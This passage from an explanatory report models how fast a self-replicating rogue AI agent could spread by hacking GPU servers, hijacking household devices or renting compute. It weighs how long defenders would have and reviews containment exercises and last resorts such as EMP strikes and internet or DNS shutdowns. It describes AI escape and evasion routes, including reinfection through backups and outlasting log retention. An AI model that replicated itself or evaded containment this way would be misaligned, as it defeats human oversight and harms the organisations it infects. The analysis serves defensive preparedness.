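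The agent can also reinfect cleaned machines. A replica may have put a server's password into a shared store, and an old backup may contain a copy of the harness. Mandiant advises ransomware victims, who face the same problem, to restore their systems in an isolated environment and check them there, so that restoring a machine doesn't bring the intruder back.

Finding every copy also requires old records. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. An agent that doubled every three days could grow from one replica to 1,000 within those 90 days, so investigators could still trace the copies back to the first one. If it doubled every three weeks, the same growth would take seven months. By then, companies with 90-day logs would have deleted the records of the first break-ins, which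 are the best clue to where an early replica might still be running.

### Emergency plans

If an outbreak grew too large for company security teams to handle, governments would have few agreed rules to follow. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody detects the danger. They want AI developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider making incident reports compulsory.

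The number of replicas would be a poor emergency threshold by itself. A hundred replicas would reach 1,000 in about ten weeks if they doubled every three weeks, but in about eight hours if they doubled every 2.4 hours. A threshold based on the time left before the replicas reach a given number would account for this difference, although officials would need to estimate the growth rate to use it.

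The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises, in April and June 2025, about a loss of control at a leading AI company. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do, which suggests that a real response would be slow.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack. They wanted to identify the attacker quickly because they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many said that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that the agents might already have spread too far for any effective response.

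The designers chose the week rather than measuring it. Agents that double every three days would increase fivefold in that time. Agents that double every 2.4 hours would run out of suitable machines long before the week ended. Officials may need to know who is responsible before they retaliate against another country, but a company can isolate a server or close an account without knowing who started the outbreak.

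### Last resorts

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what could be done once ordinary containment has failed. He separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing now in measures that restrict what an AI could attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. That is a far worse emergency than 1,000 replicas of a small model. Vermeer considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He therefore leaves out cutting the power to a data centre and segmenting networks, though he thinks both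 are probably critical parts of any overall strategy.

**An electromagnetic pulse** from nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings give some protection. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

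**Shutting down the internet** would stop replicas from copying themselves between distant networks, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. The internet has no central switch, so stopping traffic between networks would require controlling most of the largest operators, many of them outside the United States. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it infeasible.

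The domain name system, which translates names into addresses, would be easier to shut down, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But other servers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. If the number of replicas doubled every 2.4 hours, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A capable AI might also manage without domain names. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing replica running, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

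**Other AI tools** could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. Defenders could give these tools whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But the tools would be difficult to control. One strong enough to win might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous, and restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative.

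In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But its scanning overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to protect.

Vermeer concludes that no existing technical option is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The time budget supports planning in advance, because negotiations between countries could easily take weeks and only slow growth would leave that much time.

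### The budget for each route

The next table applies the formula to the three ways of gaining computers. It assumes a limit of 1,000 replicas, steady growth at the doubling times estimated earlier, and no removals before the response. The fourth column is for a response that stops all growth at once. The last column is for a response that removes replicas one by one, and gives the longest that replicas could survive on average without the population growing.

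| Route and assumption | Doubling time | One replica to 1,000 | Time left if somebody recognises the spread at 100 | Longest average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into GPU servers, targets at hand | 2.4 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Breaking into GPU servers, one machine in 100 suitable | nearly 9 days | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 days |
| Breaking into household devices | 4 days | 40 days | 13 days | 6 days |
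| Renting, with one day's rent in hand per new replica | 17 hours | 7 days | 2.4 days | 1 day |
| Renting, with a month's rent in hand per new replica | 21 days | 7 months | 10 weeks | 30 days |

For GPU servers, the outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to find suitable targets, which no experiment has measured. The eight hours in the first row are less than a sixth of the two and a half days that OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. The four weeks in the second row are twice Mandiant's median dwell time.

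Defenders would have almost two weeks if the agent spread through household devices, but the response would be harder to carry out. If each replica were spread over 15 television boxes, as in Anthropic's test, 1,000 replicas would occupy 15,000 boxes in people's homes. The owners would have to unplug or replace them, or their internet providers would have to block them. Disabling one of a replica's 15 boxes might stop that replica for a while, but the agent could recruit another box. The four-day doubling time is also based on a projection, not a measurement.

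Cloud companies can close accounts within minutes once they know which ones to close, so on the rental route they can spend nearly all the remaining time linking the accounts to one another. It is doubtful that they would do this within 2.4 days, given that Charles Parks obtained computing under false pretences for about eight months. Even at a doubling time of 21 days, one replica would become about 3,000 in eight months.

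The response time in all five rows depends on how many replicas exist when defenders recognise the spread. If they recognised it at ten replicas instead of 100, they would have twice as long to respond on every route.
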